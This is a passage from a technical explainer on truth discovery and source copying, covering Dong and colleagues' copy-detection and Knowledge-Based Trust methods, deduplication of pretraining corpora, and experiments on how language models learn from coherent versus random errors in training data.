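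$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.144 + 0.25 \times 0.043} \approx 0.91$$

Dong and colleagues get 0.92 because they round intermediate results. They give a copy rate of 0.2 in the text, but their numbers follow from a rate of 0.8. A rate of 0.2 would give 0.56.

The result here depends mostly on the two disagreements. Without them, the three shared truths would lower the probability of independence to 0.30, since a source with an accuracy of 0.6 is somewhat unlikely to be right three times in a row. For two sources with accuracies of 0.97, three shared truths would leave the probability at 0.48, almost unchanged from the prior.

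Sources 3 and 4 both have an accuracy of 0.4. They share two true values and three false ones, and never differ. Each shared true value multiplies the odds of copying by 2.2, and each shared false value multiplies them by 6.87. Together they multiply the odds by $2.2^2 \times 6.87^3$, or about 1,570, so the probability of independence is about 0.0006. Because the two sources are equally accurate, the calculation cannot show which one copied the other.

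### Discounting the copied votes

Even a heavy copier makes some claims of its own, so discarding all its votes would waste information. Dong and colleagues instead go through the sources one at a time and give each source $S$ the fraction of a vote that is probably independent of the sources already counted:

$$I(S) = \prod_{S' \text{ counted before } S} \left(1 - c\,P(S \sim S')\right)$$

Here $P(S \sim S')$ is the probability that either source copies from the other. The program then multiplies each source's ACCU weight by $I(S)$. If this probability is close to 1 for every pair among Sources 3, 4 and 5, their claims count for about 1, 0.2 and 0.04 votes, a total of 1.24 instead of three.

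The false values are not identified in advance, so the program adds copy detection to ACCU's loop and re-estimates the probability of copying in every round. In the example from Dong and colleagues' 2009 paper, a version that ignores differences in accuracy at first gives a probability of 0.87 that Sources 1 and 2 are dependent, because the values they share have not yet been identified as true. Google still beats UW as Halevy's employer, by 1.3 votes to 1.24. Once the program has picked its first set of answers, this probability falls to 0.18, and Google's lead widens, with 1.85 votes to UW's 1.25.

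Discounting alone corrects the affiliations of Dewitt and Halevy but not Carey, for whom BEA still beats UCI by 1.25 votes to 1. The full method, which also weights sources by accuracy, switches to UCI in the fourth round and is then right about all five researchers. Copy detection has to start in the first round, because otherwise a much-copied source can win the early votes, and the mistakes it shares with its copiers then look like shared truths.

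On the bookstore data, voting produced the correct author list for 71% of the books and ACCU for 79%. Copy detection was correct for 83% without accuracy weights and 87% with them. Of the 2,916 pairs of stores with at least ten books in common, the program classified 508 as likely to be dependent. The ten most-copied stores had an average estimated accuracy of only 0.75, and a vote among those ten alone was correct for 58% of the books.

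Dong and colleagues also simulated deliberate deception. A group of false sources all gave the same wrong value for a chosen item, while 25 other sources, five of them independent, also made claims. When the false sources copied everything from one inaccurate leader, even 1,000 of them could not change the accepted answer. When each copied only half of its other claims and filled in the rest at random, six were enough to change it. Four were enough if the leader was right about everything else and the others copied 80% of its claims. In that last case, most of the shared claims are true, so they give little evidence of copying, and the group also gets high accuracy weights. Changing five answers by this method took more than 700 sources.

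### Stock prices and flight times

The largest test of these ideas on real websites used data from the Deep Web, the pages that a site generates from its database when a user fills in a form. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2012) collected figures for 1,000 stocks from 55 sites every weekday in July 2011, and times and gates for 1,200 flights from 38 sites every day in December 2011. They expected fairly clean data because mistakes about either subject are costly.

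The sites disagreed far more than expected, even though the researchers treated numbers within a small margin and times within ten minutes as equal. In one day's data, 83% of stock items and 39% of flight items had more than one value. About half of the stock conflicts the researchers checked by hand came from ambiguity, such as whether a dividend covers a quarter or a year, and a third came from outdated figures. Over half of the flight conflicts were plain errors.

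| One day's data | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of a source | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Voting | 0.908 | 0.864 |
| Voting after removing known copiers | 0.923 | 0.927 |
| Accuracy weights and copy detection | 0.892 | 0.943 |
| The same method, given measured accuracies and known copiers | 0.958 | 0.960 |

The researchers found two groups of related stock sites and five groups of related flight sites, mostly from partner logos, shared search forms and redirected queries. The 11 sites in the largest stock group all got their data from one company, but copying did little harm there because the data were good, with an accuracy of 0.92. Among the flight sites, a group of five had an accuracy of 0.71 and a group of four only 0.53. When 50 to 60% of sources gave the leading value for a flight item, that value was right only half the time.

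Accuracy weights without copy detection barely helped on the flight data. One version of ACCU scored 0.868, while TruthFinder scored 0.793, well below voting. Groups of copying sites outvoted the better sites and so received high accuracy estimates. Copy detection corrected this and averaged 0.987 over the whole month, compared with 0.887 for voting.

On stocks, the same method averaged 0.884 over the month, while voting averaged 0.922. Its copy detector treats a value close to the truth as false, so two sites that round a figure in the same way appear to share a mistake. The best methods for stocks scored each site's accuracy separately for each type of figure and averaged 0.941. The last row of the table suggests that the discounted vote works well when its inputs are right, and that most of the difficulty is in using the claims to estimate how accurate the sites are and which ones copy.

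The researchers used the airlines' own websites as the reference standard for flights. For stocks, they used a vote among five well-known financial sites, a weaker standard that may favor methods that resemble voting. Copy detection also could not correct some errors. In seven of the 20 flight errors that the researchers examined, more than half of the sources gave the same wrong value, and at most three sites besides the airline's own gave the airline's value.

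### From dozens of sites to billions of pages

Basic copy detection compares every pair of sources, so doubling the number of sources quadruples the work. For 3,182 bookstores, it took 3.2 hours on a desktop computer. In *Scaling up Copy Detection*, the same group (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) cut this to eight seconds. Their program lists the sources that make each claim, starts with the claims most likely to be false, and skips any pair of sources that shares none of those claims. About 96% of bookstore pairs had no data item in common, so the program never considered them. It also stops examining a pair once the evidence is clear, and in later rounds it updates only what has changed. On a smaller set of bookstores with checked answers, the accuracy of the final answers stayed at 0.89 with these shortcuts.

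A pretraining corpus of two billion pages contains about two quintillion pairs of pages to check for copying. Skipping pairs that share no suspicious claim would remove nearly all of them, but a popular falsehood would still leave many. If a million pages repeat it, that one claim leaves about 500 billion pairs to check.

Individual pages also contain too little evidence to detect copying. A prior copying probability of 0.5 may be reasonable for two sites in the same trade, but it is far too high for two random pages. If the prior odds of copying were one in a million, both pages had accuracies of 0.8, and each item had five possible false values, the pages would have to share five mistakes before copying became the more likely explanation. This ignores any true claims they share. Most pages make too few claims to share that many mistakes. Pooling pages by website helps, but a site can take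 its articles from many places.

The method also needs a table of claims, which software must extract from the corpus text. Paraphrasing then no longer hides copying, because "born in Wales" and "a native of Wales" become the same value. But the software can misread two pages in the same way, creating a shared error that neither page made. Shared errors can also arise without copying when many people hold the same misconception.

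### What removing duplicate documents fixes

Developers already remove one kind of copy from pretraining corpora, namely documents with nearly identical text. A typical pipeline, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), deletes exact duplicates, uses a method called MinHash to find likely near-duplicates, and checks those by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. The developers of *K2-V2* (2025) removed about 17% of their documents as exact duplicates before looking for near-duplicates.

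MinHash avoids comparing all pairs of documents by giving each one a short signature based on its overlapping word sequences. *FineWeb2* (2025), a corpus covering more than 1,000 languages, uses sequences of five words and splits each signature into 14 buckets of eight numbers. Two documents become a candidate pair if any bucket matches exactly. If $s$ is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both, the probability that they become a candidate pair is $1-(1-s^8)^{14}$. This is 92% for $s = 0.8$ but only 5% for $s = 0.5$. MinHash almost always misses a thorough paraphrase because it shares few five-word sequences with the original.

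Deduplication changes the frequencies that a model learns to match. In the example of 100 pages, suppose that 50 of the 70 false pages are near-verbatim copies of one page. Keeping one of them leaves 21 false pages and 30 true ones, and the probability of the true answer rises from 0.30 to 0.59. If the 50 pages are paraphrases, deduplication doesn't remove them and the probability stays at 0.30. Deduplication can also lower the probability of the true answer, because it removes copies whether they are true or false. If 25 of the 30 true pages reprint the same health notice and the 70 false pages are all worded differently from one another, only six true pages remain and the probability falls to 0.08.

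The best-documented benefit of deduplication is that models reproduce less of their training text word for word. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that it reduced such memorization about tenfold. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested the same models and found that deduplication reduced memorization of passages that occurred up to about 100 times in the original corpus, but not of those that occurred more often. Neither result measures whether the models' beliefs became more accurate.

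The copies that survive deduplication may be more persuasive than the ones it removes. According to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), paraphrased templates and pages with redundant content remain even after aggressive deduplication. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that models were better at applying a fact to new questions after training on varied restatements, questions and implications of it than after training on one repeated sentence. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts. The rate at which the model believed them rose from 0.08 with one document per fact to 0.28 with 100, then only to 0.32 with 500. Cutting 500 documents per fact to 100 would therefore reduce belief only slightly, and a large reduction would require cutting far below 100.

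Paraphrased copies may also matter more as models improve. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared how different documents change a model's parameters during training. In weaker models, the changes from a document and its translation were often no more similar than those from two unrelated documents. In more capable models, they were much more similar, so a translated copy acted more like an exact repeat.

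A stricter filter can compare meanings instead of wording. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes a corpus built with SemDeDup, which turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and removes documents whose lists are too similar. Together, SemDeDup and MinHash removed about 80% of a collection of manufacturing texts. Comparing meanings catches paraphrases, but it could also remove independent pages that report the same fact, and with them the agreement that truth discovery relies on. Two biographies that differ only in the birthplace may also count as duplicates. A pipeline that keeps whichever duplicate it processed first, like the one in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025), could then keep the error and delete the correction.

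Some developers give copied documents more weight. *FineWeb2* records how many near-duplicates each document had and repeats some documents up to ten times. It checks how often its quality filters reject documents with each number of copies, and repeats those with the lowest rejection rates most. Alrashed and Orabona keep documents that appear in at least two public corpora, and treat each corpus as an independent vote for quality. A model trained on their Arabic selection scored 4.5% better on benchmarks than one trained on the best single corpus. But the corpora are filtered from much of the same web, so the votes are not fully independent. The filters also test whether a page is worth keeping, so a well-written page with a false claim can pass all of them. Both methods would then give that claim more weight in training.

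## Knowledge-Based Trust: scoring websites by their facts

Search engines have traditionally judged web pages by outside signals, such as how many other pages link to them. In 2015 Dong and colleagues at Google tried to judge pages by whether their facts were correct. Their method, Knowledge-Based Trust, is the largest published attempt. It used 2.8 billion claims, extracted by software from more than two billion pages, to score 119 million pages and 5.6 million sites. The method runs the same loop as ACCU but adds a model of the extraction software, which introduces far more errors than the pages themselves contain.

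### Turning pages into claims

The software stores each claim as a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). The subject and predicate together form the data item, and the object is the value the page gives for it.

The triples came from Knowledge Vault, a Google project that tried to build a database of facts from the whole web. Existing databases had large gaps; Freebase, the biggest open one, had no birthplace for 71% of the people in it. *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) describes extractors for four kinds of content: running text, the nested HTML tags that lay out a page, tables, and annotations that site owners add for search engines.

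The text extractors first find names and link each one to its Freebase entry. They then learn how sentences express each predicate. For marriage, they take couples from Freebase, such as Barack and Michelle Obama, collect sentences that mention both people, and look for recurring wording. A classifier trained on those patterns then scores new pairs of names. The extractors for page layout work the same way but learn from the path through the HTML tags between two names. For tables, the program infers which Freebase predicate each column expresses and discards ambiguous columns.

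Patterns like these often fail. "A, the president of B" is decent evidence of A's nationality if B is a country, but not if B is a company. The same group measured extraction accuracy in an earlier study, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues' *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, which used 12 extractors and 1.6 billion distinct triples. Only about 30% of the triples they could check against Freebase were correct, and the accuracy of individual extractors ranged from 9% to 78%.

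They also traced 25 false triples back to their pages. In 11 cases the software had picked out the wrong words, for example by taking part of an album's title as the artist. In another 11 it had linked a name to the wrong thing, such as the novel *Les Misérables* instead of the Broadway show. Five had the wrong predicate, and some triples had more than one of these errors. Only one of the 25 false claims appeared on its page. The sample is small, but the imbalance is large enough that a method which counts every false triple against its page will mostly measure the software's errors.

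Counting pages does not remove such errors, because one faulty pattern can produce the same error on thousands of pages. Triples supported by 1,000 page-extractor pairs were right only 75% of the time. Agreement between different extractors was better evidence. Among triples with the same number of pairs, those found by at least eight extractors were on average 70% more accurate than those found by only one.

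### A model with two layers

The earlier study treated every combination of page and extractor as a separate source and ran ordinary truth discovery, which gives no score for the page itself. For each triple, Knowledge-Based Trust instead estimates both whether the page really makes the claim and whether the claim is true.

The extraction layer deals with what the page says. Each extractor $e$ has a recall $R_e$, the probability that it extracts a claim that the page makes, and a false-extraction rate $Q_e$, the probability that it extracts a claim that the page does not make. Write $C = 1$ if the page makes the claim, $X$ for the output of all the extractors, and $\alpha$ for the prior probability of the claim being on the page. If the extractors err independently, Bayes' rule gives

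$$\ln\frac{P(C=1 \mid X)}{P(C=0 \mid X)} = \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \sum_{e \text{ extracts it}} \ln\frac{R_e}{Q_e} + \sum_{e \text{ does not}} \ln\frac{1-R_e}{1-Q_e}$$

An extractor therefore provides evidence even when it finds nothing. If it rarely misses claims, not finding a claim is strong evidence that the page doesn't contain it.

The program does not estimate $Q_e$ directly. It estimates precision $P_e$, the share of an extractor's output that is really on the page, because precision is easier to estimate reliably. It then finds $Q_e$ from the relation

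$$\frac{Q_e}{R_e} = \frac{\gamma\,(1-P_e)}{(1-\gamma)\,P_e}$$

where $\gamma$ is the prior probability that a page makes any given claim, set to 0.25.

ACCU gives a page $w$ with accuracy $A_w$ the weight $\ln\frac{nA_w}{1-A_w}$. The truth layer is the same as ACCU, except that it multiplies this weight by the probability that the page makes the claim at all, so a doubtful extraction has little effect.

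The accuracy update also allows for doubtful extractions. If $t$ ranges over the triples that any extractor took from page $w$, the new accuracy is

$$A_w = \frac{\sum_t P(w \text{ makes claim } t)\, P(t \text{ is true})}{\sum_t P(w \text{ makes claim } t)}$$

Suppose a page definitely makes nine claims, each with a 0.95 probability of being true, and one unreliable extractor reports a tenth that is almost certainly false. A plain average would put the page's accuracy at 0.86. If there is only a 0.07 probability that the page makes the tenth claim, the formula gives 0.94.

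Extractors get new scores in the same round. An extractor's precision is the average probability that the claims it extracted are on their pages. Its recall is the share of the claims probably on those pages that it extracted. By default, the program starts every source with an accuracy of 0.8 and every extractor with a recall of 0.8 and a false-extraction rate of 0.2, and it stops after five rounds.

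### Obama's nationality

Dong and colleagues illustrate the model with eight pages and five extractors. Four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it.

| Page | What it says | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | USA | USA | USA | USA | USA | Kenya |
| 2 | USA | USA | USA | USA | N. America | – |
| 3 | USA | USA | – | USA | N. America | – |
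| 4 | USA | USA | – | USA | Kenya | – |
| 5 | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya |
| 6 | Kenya | Kenya | – | Kenya | USA | – |
| 7 | nothing | – | – | Kenya | – | Kenya |
| 8 | nothing | – | – | – | – | Kenya |

The extractors produce "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times. A method that counts each pair of page and extractor as a source ends in a tie. It may also lower its reliability estimate for Page 1 because of a claim about Kenya that the page never made.

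The example assumes that the quality of the extractors is known. The last two columns below show how much each extractor adds to the log-odds that a claim is on the page.

| Extractor | Recall | False-extraction rate | Vote if it extracts the claim | Vote if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| E2 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 3.9 | −0.7 |
| E3 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 2.8 | −4.5 |
| E4 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.4 | −0.15 |
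| E5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

E5 is equally likely to extract a claim whether or not the page makes it, so its votes are zero. With a prior of 0.5, the votes for "USA" on Page 1 add up to 4.6 + 3.9 + 2.8 + 0.4 = 11.7, so the probability that the page makes the claim is nearly 1. On Page 6 only E4 extracts "USA", and the votes against it from E1, E2 and E3 bring the total to −9.4, a probability of about 0.0001. "Kenya" on Page 7 is the least clear case. E3 extracts it and is usually correct, but E1 would almost certainly have extracted it too if the page made the claim. The total is −2.65, a probability of 0.07.

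Twelve extractions of "Kenya" thus come down to two pages, against four for "USA". If every page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten possible false values, each page multiplies the odds of its value by 15. Nine other values have no support and contribute 1 each, so

$$P(\text{USA}) = \frac{15^4}{15^4 + 15^2 + 9} = \frac{50{,}625}{50{,}859} \approx 0.995$$

and Kenya gets 0.004. Counting Page 7 as 0.07 of a page for Kenya barely changes this.

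The program then uses this result to update the extraction layer. Pages are right more often than not, so a claim that is probably false is somewhat less likely to be on the page. For Page 7, the prior probability that the page calls Obama Kenyan falls from 0.5 to 0.4, which lowers the final probability from about 0.07 to 0.045. In tests on the full data, the probabilities were less well calibrated when the program skipped this step.

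The extraction layer only identifies what each page states. The choice between the two answers still depends on how many pages give each one, here four for USA and two for Kenya. If those counts were reversed, the same calculation would give Kenya a probability of 0.995.

### Small pages and huge sites

About 74% of the pages with any triples had fewer than five, while 15 websites had more than 100 million each, enough to overload individual computers. Dong and colleagues therefore let the size of a source vary. The smallest source is one predicate on one page, such as all the birth dates on that page. If it has fewer than five triples, the program merges it with the same predicate on other pages of the site, and if necessary with the rest of the site. The program randomly splits any source with more than 10,000 triples into smaller ones.

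In one example from the paper, a site has 1,000 pages with one triple each, all with different predicates, and a source may have 5 to 500 triples. Merging by predicate doesn't help, so the program pools the whole site and then splits it into two random halves of 500. The halves are arbitrary, but each has enough triples for a stable estimate. Merging and splitting together cut the total running time almost in half.

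The method does not detect copying, which would have taken too much computation for billions of sources, and it keeps ACCU's assumption that wrong answers are spread evenly. The researchers tried a variant that estimates each wrong answer's popularity from the data, but it performed worse because they had not found a way to combine it with uncertain extractions. The version they ran on the web was therefore poorly suited to recognizing a false claim that many sites repeat.

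### How much reference facts help

To test the model, the researchers labelled triples by checking them against Freebase. They counted a triple as true if it was in Freebase and false if Freebase had a different value for the same data item. If Freebase had no value, they left the triple out. They also counted as false any triple that made no sense, such as an athlete weighing more than 1,000 pounds. This gave 1.3 billion labelled triples, of which 11.5% were true.

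They ran each model twice, once with the default starting values and once with each source's starting accuracy set to the share of its triples that were correct according to Freebase. Extractors also got starting values from the labels. Square loss is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the label (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. The ranking score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well the model ranks true triples above false ones, so higher is better.

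| Model | Square loss, default start | Square loss, Freebase start | Ranking, default start | Ranking, Freebase start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.131 | 0.063 | 0.454 | 0.630 |
| Two layers | 0.105 | 0.054 | 0.439 | 0.693 |
| Two layers, with merging and splitting | 0.090 | 0.059 | 0.449 | 0.631 |

Starting from Freebase's reference facts helped more than adding the second layer. It cut the two-layer model's loss by nearly half, from 0.105 to 0.054. Adding the second layer cut the loss by only 20% with the default start and 14% with the Freebase start. With the default start, the second layer did not improve the ranking.

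The results without reference facts are weaker than they look. Since 11.5% of the labelled triples are true, giving every triple a probability of 0.115 would produce a loss of 0.102. The two-layer model with default values did slightly worse, though the comparison is approximate because the model gave no probability for 15% of the triples. But its ranking score was far above the 0.115 expected from a random order. This suggests that agreement between sources helped the model considerably in ranking triples by how likely they were to be true, even though its probabilities were often badly off.

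The size of the gain from Freebase is also uncertain, because Freebase supplied both the better starting values and the test answers. If a page has a single triple and Freebase confirms it, the page starts with an accuracy of 1. This raises the estimated probability of that triple, which may also be in the test. In their earlier study, Dong and colleagues noted that starting from these labels made a one-layer model overfit when sources were small. The ranking score rose from 0.499 to 0.511 when they used 10% of the labels, and to 0.589 when they used all of them. The larger gain may come from having more reference facts or from more overlap with the test. Merging, which reduces this sort of overfitting, also made the two-layer model worse with the Freebase start (0.059 instead of 0.054), although it helped with the default start. Dong and colleagues instead attribute this to good starting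 values helping most when sources are small and have little data of their own.

Some of the labels are wrong. In the earlier study, the researchers checked 20 triples that were labeled false even though their program gave them a probability of 1. Ten were correct, but Freebase lacked the value, such as another member of a film's cast, or gave "USA" where the page said "New York City". Eight were extraction errors that one or two extractors had repeated on many pages. In one case Freebase was plainly wrong, and the last was hard to judge.

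### Accurate sites and popular sites

Dong and colleagues also checked sites by hand, which gives evidence that does not depend on Freebase. They drew 100 sites at random from those scoring above 0.9 and looked at ten triples from each. A site passed if at least nine triples were true, at least nine were correctly extracted, at least nine concerned the site's main subject, and the facts were not mostly trivial. Eighty-five sites passed, and none of the others failed because of false statements. Twelve failed because their facts were trivial, two because the facts were off-topic and two because of extraction errors, with one site failing on two counts.

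This is good evidence that a high score usually means an accurate site. The researchers did not run the same check on low-scoring sites, so it can't show how many accurate sites the method scores too low.

Sites with high accuracy scores were often obscure. Only 20 of the 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and across 2,000 random sites, accuracy scores and PageRank were almost unrelated. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by factual accuracy. A site in the bottom half could still have scored close to 0.8, because 52% of all sites scored above that, so the ranking alone doesn't show that the gossip sites had low scores.

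Forums also tended to score low. On Yahoo Answers, for instance, someone wrote that the actress Catherine Zeta-Jones is from New Zealand, but she was born in Wales.

### What the scores leave out

Trivial facts can raise a site's score without being much evidence of its reliability. One site about Hindi films got credit for repeatedly stating that a film's language was Hindi. Dong and colleagues suggest giving less weight to predicates that nearly always have the same value. They also want to ignore facts outside a site's main subject. For example, a directory of South American businesses may name the right country for every city but list the wrong phone numbers.

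These weaknesses would matter more if money depended on the score. In Communications of the ACM's *True or False?*, the software engineer Tim Farley predicted that people who work to raise sites' search rankings would do whatever it takes. They could easily fill a site with correct birth dates copied from elsewhere. Copied facts are a problem even when no one intends to cheat, because a site that takes its facts from Wikipedia earns a high score for Wikipedia's work. The researchers list sites with scraped content among their unsolved problems.

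The method's largest limitation is its coverage. The 119 million pages with scores each had at least five correctly extracted triples, by the model's estimate. They make up about 6% of the pages in the data, and about 22% of sites have scores. The predicates also come from Freebase, so the method scores a site on facts such as birthplaces, employers and film casts. A health site's score could reflect the birth dates it gives for famous doctors rather than what it says about vaccines.

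### What became of the method

After the paper appeared, some news sites reported that Google would start ranking pages by their accuracy. Google told Computerworld that the work was research and that it had no definite plan to build it into any product. Dong (2023) writes in *Generations of Knowledge Graphs* that the wider project of extracting facts from the whole web yielded less than its builders had hoped. Extraction produced about 100 million triples with a probability above 0.9. Google's own Knowledge Graph, which supplies the fact boxes beside search results, had 18 billion at the time, mostly from well-kept databases. The Knowledge Graph also needed facts that were 99% accurate, according to the slides of Dong's 2014 talk, also titled *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*. Extraction did reach commercial use for sites that present facts in a regular layout, such as film databases.

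Several recent systems score sites without checking their facts against one another. *CrediBench* (2025) trains models to predict a site's credibility from its links, its text and how both change over time. *CRED-1* (2026) combines a site's category on hand-made lists, the number of its claims that fact-checkers have examined, its traffic and its age. *DataRecycle* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites Knowledge-Based Trust as a motivation, but scores a page by its citations, density of names and numbers, and neutral tone. These signals are available for many more pages than extracted facts are. But *DataRecycle* would give a high score to a neutral, well-referenced page full of wrong figures.

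### Language models as extractors

Language models extract facts much better than the software of 2014 did, at least from short passages. Liu and colleagues gave 11 models passages of roughly 1,000 to 4,800 characters and asked for a particular figure, such as Germany's solar capacity in a given year. Ten of the models found the right value in 92.5 to 99% of 200 cases. The researchers chose the cases partly by a confidence measure, so the cases may have been easier than average.

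Scoring a website is harder because it requires extracting every claim without knowing in advance what to look for. *AutoSchemaKG* (Bai, Fan and colleagues, 2025) did this for 3% of the Common Crawl pages in Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, using the small model Llama-3-8B. For triples that relate two named things, another language model judged precision to be 96% and recall 85%. In the 2014 data, about 30% of extracted triples were correct, although that figure also counts errors on the pages themselves.

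Pages with tables and lists of attributes supplied most of Knowledge Vault's confident triples, but extracting facts from them is still difficult. In *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the output of several models with hand-marked triples, using F1, which combines precision and recall. On unfamiliar sites, the best models reached 77% after people had removed menus and advertisements, compared with 46% for earlier methods. On whole pages, the best result was 28%. The strongest models tested were GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both long since superseded, so current models may do considerably better.

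The amount of computation needed is a further obstacle. Bai and colleagues used 52,300 hours of GPU time on their 3% sample of web pages, so all of Dolma's Common Crawl pages would take about 1.7 million hours at the same rate. For sites with a regular layout, Sun and colleagues had a language model write a short extraction script for each site, which an ordinary processor could run. The scripts took about 1/3,000 of the time that a small language model needed. They reached an F1 of 61% on cleaned pages but did not work on whole pages.

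When triples don't use a fixed list of predicates, a program also has to recognize which ones make the same claim before truth discovery can count the sources for it. For example, "Obama, was born in, Honolulu" and "Obama, place of birth, Honolulu" are the same claim. Knowledge Vault avoided this problem by accepting only Freebase's predicates, but this meant ignoring everything else on the page.

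With better extraction, most false triples would come from false claims on the page rather than from misreadings. If pages were right 80% of the time and an extractor had a precision of 96%, then of every 100 triples, about 19 would repeat a false claim from the page and four would be misreadings. In the 2014 sample of 25 false triples, 24 were misreadings and one repeated a false claim from the page.

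## How next-token training treats consistent and random errors

Developers rarely know which claims in a corpus are false, so it would help if training corrected some errors on its own. A model that minimized its loss exactly would only give each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the corpus. But real models don't reach that minimum, and they might favor true answers more than the corpus does, for instance because true answers are easier to learn than false ones.

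A fair test needs equal numbers of true and false answers, since otherwise frequency alone could explain the result. It also has to separate random errors from coherent ones. Random errors, such as slips in a calculation, follow no pattern a model can learn. Coherent errors come from one consistent rule or belief, as when a whole class learns the wrong formula.

### A right and a wrong solution to every problem

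Krestnikov tested both consistent and random errors in more than 500 training runs. The main models follow the design of GPT-2 but are much smaller, with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All of them were trained from scratch, so they had no earlier exposure to mathematics. The main corpus has 5,000 problems, and each appears once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one.

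One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In the corpus with random errors, an arbitrary mistake in one step might give 2x + 11. In the corpus with coherent errors, the solutions to every problem of the same type use the same false rule. For brackets, that rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5 here.

### Why one wrong answer is a poor comparison

One test is to show a model a problem and check whether it gives the right solution a higher probability than a wrong one. This works for coherent errors, which allow only one wrong answer per problem, but it is misleading for random errors.

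Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong answers, and a model that only matches corpus frequencies gives 50% to the right answer and 5% to each wrong one. The right answer is more probable than any single wrong answer, so the model gets every pairwise comparison right. The right answer's relative probability in each comparison is also high, at 50/(50 + 5), or 91%. But the model still gives half its probability to wrong answers, the same share as in the corpus.

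Krestnikov's correction is to add up every wrong answer that the error-generating program could have produced. If $c$ is the correct solution and $F$ is the set of possible false ones, the right answer's share is

$$\frac{p(c)}{p(c) + \sum_{f \in F} p(f)}$$

A model that matches frequencies scores 50%, however many wrong answers there are. Anything reliably above 50% suggests a preference for the truth.

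With random errors, the 86-million-parameter models ranked the right answer above one sampled wrong answer in 87.4% of pairs, and gave it 77.6% of their combined probability. After correcting the comparison to include all possible wrong answers, the right answer's share was 59.0%. The two uncorrected figures overstate the distance from 50% by a factor of three to four.

### Random errors

The 59.0% is a modest preference, and on the main corpus it appeared only at the largest size. The right answer's share was 18.6% at 3.5 million parameters, 31.6% at 12 million and 44.1% at 26 million. These low figures don't mean that small models prefer falsehood, because a model that can't do the algebra spreads its probability over wrong answers whatever it was trained on, which could hide a slight preference for truth. In a related test, a 3.5-million-parameter model trained only on correct solutions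 gave them a share of 64.1%, compared with 99.7% at 86 million.

On a second corpus, where each problem appears with either a right or a wrong solution but not both, the preference appeared at a smaller model size. The shares were 50.2%, 57.6%, 59.0% and 59.4%, from the smallest model to the largest. The results on the two corpora agree for the largest models but differ for the 12- and 26-million-parameter models.

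Even the corrected measure may slightly overstate the models' preference for truth, because it counts only the wrong answers on the list. A model can also put probability on wrong answers that the program would never produce. If it gave 50% to the right answer, 40% to listed errors and 10% to unlisted ones, the share would be 55.6% without any preference for truth. With the right answer still at 50%, a share of 59% would require about 15% of the probability to fall outside the list. Krestnikov checked the measure on models trained without errors, where it worked well at large sizes, but acknowledges that this doesn't rule out a bias in models trained on contradictions.

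Even when random errors outnumbered correct solutions, the models favored correct solutions more than their frequency in training would predict. With two wrong solutions for every right one, matching the training frequencies would give the right answer a share of 33.3%, and with four it would give 20%. The 86-million-parameter models gave it 40.9% and 31.4%, on problems whose right and wrong solutions were equally long.

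A model can output the right answer even when that answer has only 31% of the probability, because the other 69% is divided among many alternatives. Krestnikov also had the models write solutions, always choosing the most probable next token. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, while those trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%. On factoring problems, they solved 70.4% and 38.3%, respectively. Part of this gap comes from how wrong answers split the probability, so it shows a difference in behavior but doesn't measure how much the models favor truth.

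### Coherent errors

With coherent errors and equal frequencies, the right answer's share on the main corpus was between 43.5% and 48.8%. The shortfall from 50% may reflect solution length rather than a preference for the false rule, because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average and each extra character usually lowers a string's probability. Among problems with solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. On the second corpus, it was between 49.3% and 49.9%.

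Models rank the false answer first more often as the false rule becomes more common. When the false rule made up 60% of the corpus, the smallest models ranked the false answer first in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they did so in 90%. Random errors had a much weaker effect. When they made up 80% of the corpus, a model of the same size still ranked the right answer above a sampled wrong one in 64% of pairs, though that figure comes from a single training run. For the reasons above, the comparison cannot show that models trained on random errors prefer the truth, but it does show that errors do much more damage when they agree with each other.

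Neural networks learn by averaging over many examples, which helps to explain the difference. Each example moves the parameters towards its own answer. Random errors move them in many directions and largely cancel out, whereas errors that follow the same false rule add up, just as examples of the correct rule do. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, found signs of this averaging when they trained models on text with random errors. With as much noise as correct data, training was unstable until they made each batch (the examples averaged before every update) twelve times larger.

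A false rule may be at a disadvantage if other material contradicts it. When Krestnikov added steps that checked results against another area of mathematics, models trained on coherent errors ranked the right answer first in 61 to 71% of pairs. The figure for derivatives also rose, from 35% to 56%, when ordinary correct problems from other areas made up a quarter of the corpus, but it rose less when they made up half. Neither experiment used the corrected measure. If the effect is real, a false belief with few testable consequences would be harder to correct than one that conflicts with many other facts.

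### Errors a model can predict

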